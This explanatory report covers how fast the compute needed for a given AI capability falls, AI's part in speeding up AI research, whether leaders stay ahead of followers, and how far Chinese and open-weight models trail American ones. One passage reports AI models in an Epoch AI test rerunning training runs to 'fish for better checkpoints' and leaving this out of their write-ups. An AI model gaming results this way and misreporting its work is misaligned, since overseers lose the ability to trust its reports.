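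The critic's main objection to the catch-up analysis was that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 probably produced most of the steep trend, because both are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the researcher reran the numbers without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Three score levels that included neither model also showed steep falls, of 17-fold, 26-fold and 17-fold a year. The critic withdrew the claim, but pointed out that nearly all of the drop from 57 to 44 was probably due to Grok 3 alone, and that a method whose results vary so widely can't be very reliable. The analysis also left out OpenAI's o1, a closed model that may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, because nobody outside the company had a good enough estimate of its compute.

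Benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. Test questions leak into training text (contamination), and developers tune their models to well-known tests. Both probably favour newer models. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with those they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. With k at 0.168, that difference corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. If the effect is real, it could noticeably inflate a trend measured over two years, but it could not make a threefold rate look like a sixtyfold one.

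By the end of the exchange, the two sides were fairly close. The researcher forecast that the compute needed for one capability level would fall twentyfold over the following year, and the critic forecast about thirteenfold. The critic thought even thirteenfold would overstate true catch-up progress, but agreed that threefold was too low.

### How long a hundredfold fall takes

If compute requirements fall by a factor r each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln r years.

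| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall | Range | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 4.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 linked benchmarks | About 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Catch-up analysis, median | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 200× (author's overall view) | 1.7 |
| Catch-up analysis, weighted average | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | About 60× | 2× to 200× (author's overall view) | 1.1 |

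At the chip prices given earlier, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would let a developer match the results of a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run for between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year and the price performance of chips also doubles every two years, the cost falls a hundredfold in about 3.2 years. With yearly factors of six and sixty, this takes about 2.2 years and 1.0 year.

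For estimating how soon others can match a frontier model, a reasonable rate is a fall in compute of about tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years. This fits the median in the appendix of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the critic's forecast, and the more stable levels in the catch-up analysis. The threefold rate leaves out reinforcement learning and distillation, and the sixtyfold rate depends too much on a few erratic trend lines. As a rough cross-check, the price of running a model of given quality, adjusted for the number of tokens used, suggests a somewhat lower rate. The tenfold estimate could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. All these rates apply to capabilities that someone has already reached and don't show how quickly better methods advance the frontier.

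### Whether AI is speeding up efficiency research

These rates describe the past, and progress may have sped up since. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This acceleration could have come from a new kind of training that people invented, without help from AI.

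Evidence about AI's own contribution comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

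This is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was built with the linking method described above. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

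AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

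A doubling of overall progress would require more than a doubling in the methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.) Progress comes from two sources, growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate *c*, and efficiency used to grow at rate *a*, then doubling the total means that efficiency has to grow at

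2(*c* + *a*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

This is 2.5 times the old rate if *c* is half of *a*, and three times if the two are equal, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Because these are exponential growth rates, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become a 16-fold to 27-fold gain. With the lower figure of 1.4 for the acceleration, it would become about six- or sevenfold. METR's estimates therefore range from a modest change to a dramatic one.

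Cotra also estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report informally. The estimate assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in developing new methods, so labour must speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. It also allows for good ideas getting harder to find. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a much weaker conclusion. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and under standard economic assumptions Kwa found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute even this weaker conclusion.

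AI models are clearly good at making existing training code run faster, which saves chip time but needn't reduce the number of operations. Anthropic tests each new model on this. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed of the code in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. In a small contest to train an image classifier quickly, described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their improvement by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. The newer Claude Fable made more substantial changes and set a record.

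Inventing a new training method from start to finish is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a method that people had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Besides the usual single reward for each attempt, the method uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, to work out which parts of the attempt to change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to start from, but no internet access.

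Neither model came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but only 15% at equal training time, because its method made training much slower. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats and Sol's left them out, so a person had to check everything.

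Epoch AI then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score, with a partial reconstruction of the published method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

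The two sets of findings are compatible. At Anthropic, people choose the questions and judge the results while AI does much of the coding and analysis, so research can speed up a great deal before any model can run a project alone. Epoch AI's test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. On balance, the evidence suggests some acceleration from AI by late 2026, at least inside one leading company. There is much weaker evidence that the compute other developers need is falling faster as a result, since they would have to learn Anthropic's methods or have AI tools of similar quality.

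## How one efficiency gain helps both followers and leaders

If a new method cuts training costs tenfold, a follower can reproduce an existing model for a tenth of the price. The leading developer can use the same method to get ten times as much training from its existing budget. In Pilz and colleagues' model, both effects occur at once, so capabilities spread to poorer developers while the richest stay ahead. Other researchers have since argued that this lead will shrink until it hardly matters.

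### One curve, two shifts

The first section gave the model's formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h (earlier *h*) gives the number of operations that i dollars buy, and f_a (earlier *a*) gives the performance those operations produce. Performance is a directly measurable quantity, such as loss on unseen text. A capability is something a model can do, such as solving coding problems, and a model gains it when its performance passes a certain level. Capabilities can appear suddenly even though performance rises smoothly with compute.

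Plotting performance against spending gives a single rising curve. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, and either one moves the curve. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor m, so that each dollar now does the work of m dollars. The new curve is

f_new(i) = f_old(m × i)

An m-fold efficiency gain shifts the curve of performance against spending, and this single shift can be described in two ways. A developer can spend i/m and get the performance that used to cost i. This is the access effect, which shifts the curve to the left. A developer that still spends i gets f_old(m × i), which is more than it got before. This is the performance effect, which shifts the curve upwards.

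The two effects can differ a lot in size. If the graph shows spending on a logarithmic scale, the leftward shift is the same everywhere, but the upward shift depends on how steep the curve is at a developer's budget. A small efficiency gain improves performance a lot where the curve is steep and hardly at all where it is flat, though even then followers benefit from the lower price. Much of the disagreement about who gains from efficiency is about how steep the curve is for the biggest spenders.

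### Three developers and one capability

Suppose that training a model with capability X costs $100 million, and that three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. These budgets correspond roughly to a company at the frontier, a company that trains models without trying to lead, and an academic group or individual. Suppose also that everyone learns of each efficiency gain immediately, and that nobody can use a model that someone else has trained.

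The billion-dollar developer can train X straight away. The $10 million developer has to wait for a tenfold fall in cost, and the $100,000 developer for a thousandfold fall. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, these waits are ln 10 / ln r and ln 1,000 / ln r years, respectively.

| | At the start | After a tenfold fall | After a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at threefold yearly progress | 0 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
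| Time at sixfold yearly progress | 0 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Cost of X | $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| What $1 billion buys, as a multiple of X | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| What $10 million buys, as a multiple of X | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| What $100,000 buys, as a multiple of X | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The two rates are the earlier estimates from pretraining loss and from the linked benchmarks of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The tenfold rate better fits the evidence on catching up and gives waits of one year and three years. If the price performance of chips also doubles every two years, the longest wait in the table falls from 6.3 to 4.8 years.

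By the time the $10 million developer can train X, the billion-dollar developer can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. By the time the $100,000 developer can also train X, that figure has risen to $1 trillion. The billion-dollar developer always has 100 times as much compute as the $10 million developer and 10,000 times as much as the $100,000 developer. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest spenders could use this lasting lead for defence.

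The example probably overstates the leader's advantage slightly, because it leaves out what followers can learn from the leader's results and outputs. Followers can also specialise. Pilz and colleagues mention smaller models that did much worse than GPT-4 on general tests but better in niches such as finance and role-playing.

### When the assumptions fail

Leaders have been raising their budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in spending on frontier training at about threefold a year. At that pace, the billion-dollar developer would spend $10 billion after 2.1 years, and its advantage in compute over the $10 million developer would grow from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. After 6.3 years it would be spending $1 trillion, so the trend can't continue for long.

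Cheaper training may encourage leaders to spend more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that this depends on how readily companies replace other goods with AI when its price falls. The share of their spending that goes to AI will rise if they do so readily, and fall if AI is mainly useful in combination with other things they have to buy. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes another reason for large developers to expand. A company trains a model once and can then run many copies of it. With twice the compute, it can train a model that is more efficient to run and also run more copies, so its output more than doubles.

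Secrecy also widens the gap. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers can hire many of the best researchers, who may find improvements that the developers keep to themselves. If publicly known methods cut costs only twofold a year, the waits in the example lengthen to 3.3 and 10 years, regardless of the leader's private progress.

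*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much private advantages matter. It relates the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5. Differences between companies could be much larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft about 60 times. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

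At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to the amount of compute. The top model in the last period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top model in the first, a far larger difference than any company's advantage in efficiency. Private methods mattered most for small models. A company's advantage may also come from better data or from using a stronger model as a teacher, rather than from a secret algorithm. So secrecy was probably not the main reason leaders stayed ahead up to early 2025. It may matter more now, because METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic that came after the period the data cover.

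The model also assumes that a gain multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. The move from LSTMs to transformers helped developers with more compute by a larger factor, and gains of that sort widen the gap. They also make yearly rates misleading for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. A small developer that already uses transformers gets that factor of two once, however fast the measured trend rises. The $100,000 developer might therefore wait much longer than 6.3 years if the threefold rate comes mostly from gains at large scale.

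Some gains favour small developers instead. Tucker and colleagues considered improvements that work like adding a fixed amount of data, as when a model carries over what it learned from another dataset. A million extra examples help a developer with a thousand far more than one with a billion, who would barely benefit. Better filtering of training text, which made a large difference in Patel and Han's small models, may have a similar effect.

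Scarce data can narrow or widen the gap between leaders and followers. In the Chinchilla equation, a developer with D tokens cannot get the loss below 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69, however large its model. If the leader has used all the public text, extra compute helps it little, and followers with the same text can catch up. The gap widens if the leader has good data that nobody else can get. Better algorithms can relieve the shortage, because many of them let a model learn more from each example.

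The effect on the gap between leader and followers also depends on how value rises with performance. If a system has no value until its performance passes a threshold, an efficiency gain may lift only the leader over it. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which become a mass product only once they perform well enough. The first company to reach that level has the market to itself until costs fall further, so the gap widens for a time.

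A performance ceiling narrows the gap between leaders and followers. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader in that task has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that responds to a few fixed commands and doesn't become more useful when it learns to recognise rare words. Diminishing returns also narrow the gap, but more gradually, because each further increase in compute improves performance less.

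But even when a score is close to its maximum, a small improvement can be valuable. Tucker and colleagues compare a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time with one that manages 99.9%. The second system scores less than one point higher, but on average it completes 999 tasks before its first error, compared with 99 for the first. It could be worth far more to a bank that processes payments automatically.

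In winner-takes-all markets, leaders can keep their income even when cheaper training shrinks their performance advantage, because an efficiency gain that everyone shares doesn't change who is first. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and litigation as examples where a small edge over an opponent can be enough to win. An early leader can also build its model into products that customers already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software. Customers may then stay even when a rival's model is just as good.

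### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will outweigh rising budgets. They compare a "meek" model, trained on a small, fixed budget, with one from a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, both benefit from chips that give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms that are 2.8 times as efficient.

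They take the loss of a well-trained model to be 1070 / C^0.155 + 1.7, where C is compute. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the leader's by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14 times. After t years, the difference in loss is

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155]

The gap starts at zero and grows as the leader pulls away. It peaks at about 0.20 after

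t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

and then shrinks, to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The leader's compute is still growing faster, but each tenfold increase removes only 30% of the loss that remains above the minimum, and the leader soon has very little left to remove. By year twenty it would be spending over $100 trillion on a single run. Its budget would have to stop growing long before that, which would only help the follower.

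The time the gap takes to peak depends on the scaling law. With the older, flatter curve from Kaplan's team at OpenAI, it would be about a decade. The leader's later spending matters much less. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson modeled investment growth slowing or stopping after five years, the gap hardly changed.

A gap of 0.01 in loss is hard to interpret, so the paper also measures how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Its formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 220 after twenty years. The models become harder to tell apart, although 220 tokens is still only a long paragraph. On a benchmark, the leader's advantage also rises and then falls, and it lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

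The data they had in 2025 gave mixed support. On MMLU-Pro, the best model overall lost much of its lead over the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. That is the price of running a model, though, and in their analysis running costs fall faster than training costs. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The largest gap came in 2023 and 2024, whereas their training model predicted a peak around 2027.

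They also point out that the argument assumes models learn from a fixed body of human text. A model can get only so good at predicting that text, but reinforcement learning lets it learn skills that aren't in it. They are unsure whether convergence would hold with reinforcement learning, or in competitive settings where a small difference in skill decides who wins. This is a serious limitation of the argument, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress at the frontier.

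### What would separate the two views

The MIT group behind the convergence argument has since qualified it. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who first made the argument, show that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the leader and the follower both approach that limit and the gap eventually closes. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Increasing compute a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises log log C only from 3.8 to 4.1.

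The double logarithm appears because both developers' compute grows exponentially, at different rates. Taking the logarithm once turns the two growth curves into straight lines with different slopes, so the ratio between them approaches a constant. Taking it again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. So the leader has a lasting advantage on any measure that grows at least as fast as log log C.

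One pair of measures shows how much this matters. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It has no upper limit, while the success rate on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues projected both from the same trend, comparing the frontier with a developer that stayed at GPT-4's training budget. Their formula gives these values:

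| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Follower's success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

Between the fifth and tenth years, the gap in success rate falls from about 47 percentage points to 8, while the leader's time horizon grows from about 15 times the follower's to more than 200 times. A programmer who checks an AI system's work every four hours would find the two models increasingly similar, but one who wants to hand over a whole project would find them increasingly different. Chess shows both patterns. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a supercomputer no longer has a useful advantage against people, but a stronger engine can still beat a weaker one.

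These projections are illustrations rather than forecasts. They assume that time horizons keep doubling every seven months and that training compute drives the growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also links time horizons to compute, and in its model spending on compute helps produce better algorithms too. But *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute, and suggests that methods such as reinforcement learning caused this. If those methods spread, followers could do better than the table shows.

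Both sides expect a developer on a fixed budget to reach any given capability eventually, as long as shared progress continues. They disagree about whether the leader will still have an advantage worth paying for. Both also predict convergence on ordinary benchmarks, so observing it can't settle the disagreement. A better test would compare the best model that a fixed sum can train each year with the best model overall, using a measure without a ceiling. If the gap peaked and then shrank while the leader's compute kept growing faster, that would support the convergence argument in its original, stronger form. If the gap stayed constant or grew, Pilz and colleagues would be right that the leader's advantage lasts.

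The Epoch Capabilities Index could be used to measure the gap between leaders and followers. In the version that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a leader that always has a hundred times the follower's compute stays about 0.77 units ahead, nearly three quarters of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's tripled every year, the gap would widen by 0.18 units a year. Epoch AI already tracks the best scores on the index, which rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

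The fixed-budget side is harder to measure, because few developers publish what their models cost to train. Researchers would also have to exclude models trained on a leader's outputs, or they would mistake gains from distillation for gains from cheaper training. Fogelson and colleagues suggest also watching revenue, because it shows what customers will pay for a better model. If larger models stopped bringing in enough extra revenue to cover their cost, leaders would have little reason to keep increasing their budgets, and the gap in compute itself could start to close.

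## Who can train a frontier or near-frontier model

By mid-2025, twelve organisations had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the Chinese companies that have since come closest to the American leaders, were not among them. They had produced strong models with less compute, usually some months after an American company had reached the same capability. Whether this makes the field more open depends on how long the delay is and how much of the followers' progress comes from cheaper training rather than from copying the leaders' models.

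### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and popular open models, and found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. The rest came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Saudi Aramco and three Chinese developers: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Another 22 models may also have exceeded the threshold. Many developers don't publish the information needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI estimated many of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

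Only two models on the list had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, but the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

Forecasters expected the number of models trained with large amounts of compute to grow quickly. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Because a single company can release several models a year, neither forecast shows how many developers to expect.

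A fixed amount of compute is in any case a poor guide to who is near the frontier, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less. A later Epoch AI dataset gives both the compute and the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for some well-known models:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
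| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with about an eleventh of the compute. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative and the scores have margins of several points, but these uncertainties are too small to explain the difference in compute. All three Chinese models did far better than GPT-4 with a fraction of its compute. The same change happened within one company, Z.ai, whose older GLM-4 took an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as much as GLM-4.7.

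### The rising cost of staying at the frontier

At the chip prices Denain and Wu assumed, a pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. Many companies could afford one such run, but a developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep paying for new runs and for the experiments it uses to decide what to run.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that spending on frontier training grows about threefold a year. Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, gives two- to threefold. The newest model isn't always the most expensive to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, probably because a larger run would have delayed the release. The total cost of developing GPT-5 was probably still higher, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.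 Only about a tenth of the 2024 spending went to final runs, so a newcomer that had to find its own methods would have had to spend far more than the cost of a final run.

Total compute budgets have grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending, but a company with that many chips can move some of them to training.

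The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls roughly tenfold each year, while leading developers' budgets grow three- or fourfold. Last year's best model therefore becomes cheaper to match, but the cost of matching the current best model rises each year.

### How many months the followers trail

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it resamples the benchmark results many times and treats the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. By this rule, open-weight models trailed by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. Under a stricter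 rule that requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the delay for early 2026 grows from four months to six.

Epoch AI separately compared models by country and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average lag for open-weight models is shorter partly because of the lenient rule, and probably also because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in the earlier years.

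The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer delays in its own tests. Its scale is much like the one Ho, Denain and colleagues built, but CAISI rates the difficulty of each task rather than each benchmark.

CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times DeepSeek's odds.

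DeepSeek's own results suggested a delay of about two months. The estimates differ because of the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

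Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that a couple of such tests have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score. It also criticises CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in a simple set-up, with a command line and a fixed token limit, when developers train them to work inside more elaborate coding tools. Followers' models may therefore be more useful in practice than these scores suggest. But a developer can't tune its model to a test it has never seen, and Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. For general ability, the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

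Estimates differ on whether the gap has narrowed. Interconnects reports that it has stayed between roughly 3 and 7 months on Epoch AI's index since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that it narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, and these figures show the steepest narrowing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the Chinese shortfall at 10 to 15% over the year before May 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% by October. But Stanford's AI Index had already reported a gap of 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), so the figures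 can't all measure the same thing. A percentage gap also shrinks automatically as both sides approach the maximum score, a problem Fogelson and colleagues identified with any measure that has a ceiling.

### Kimi K3 and the other releases of mid-2026

Three Chinese companies released or previewed models close to the American frontier in June and July 2026: first Z.ai with GLM-5.2, then Moonshot with Kimi K3 and Alibaba with a preview of Qwen3.8 Max. According to *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), this unsettled investors because they had expected the enormous cost of training to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, but the Chinese models were nearly as good and far cheaper to use.

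Kimi K3 drew the most attention. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. In front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

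*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), checked that conclusion against two indexes. On the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Moonshot's K3 trailed the US frontier by about a month and a half. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, areas where Moonshot had concentrated. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score of 155.5 calculated from the first results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

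The gap was even wider on computer break-ins. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, whereas the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at such work a month earlier.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind closed models vary by source and by task. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar at cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. In October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, became the best open-weight model on a version of the ECI for cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight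 models* estimates its lag at six to seven months.

| Follower | Period or release | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, lenient rule | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | January to May 2026 | ECI, lenient rule | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 | CAISI |
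| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | ECI for cyber tasks | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

These figures all give the age of the American model that a follower has just matched. How long a new capability will stay with its first developer depends instead on how long a follower will take to match today's best model. This delay is longer than the backward-looking one if the leader is improving faster than the follower. By extending the trends, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese developer would take about nine to eleven months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Leaders also test models before announcing them and keep some from general release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six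 weeks before the announcement.

The American companies soon moved ahead again. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the ECI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

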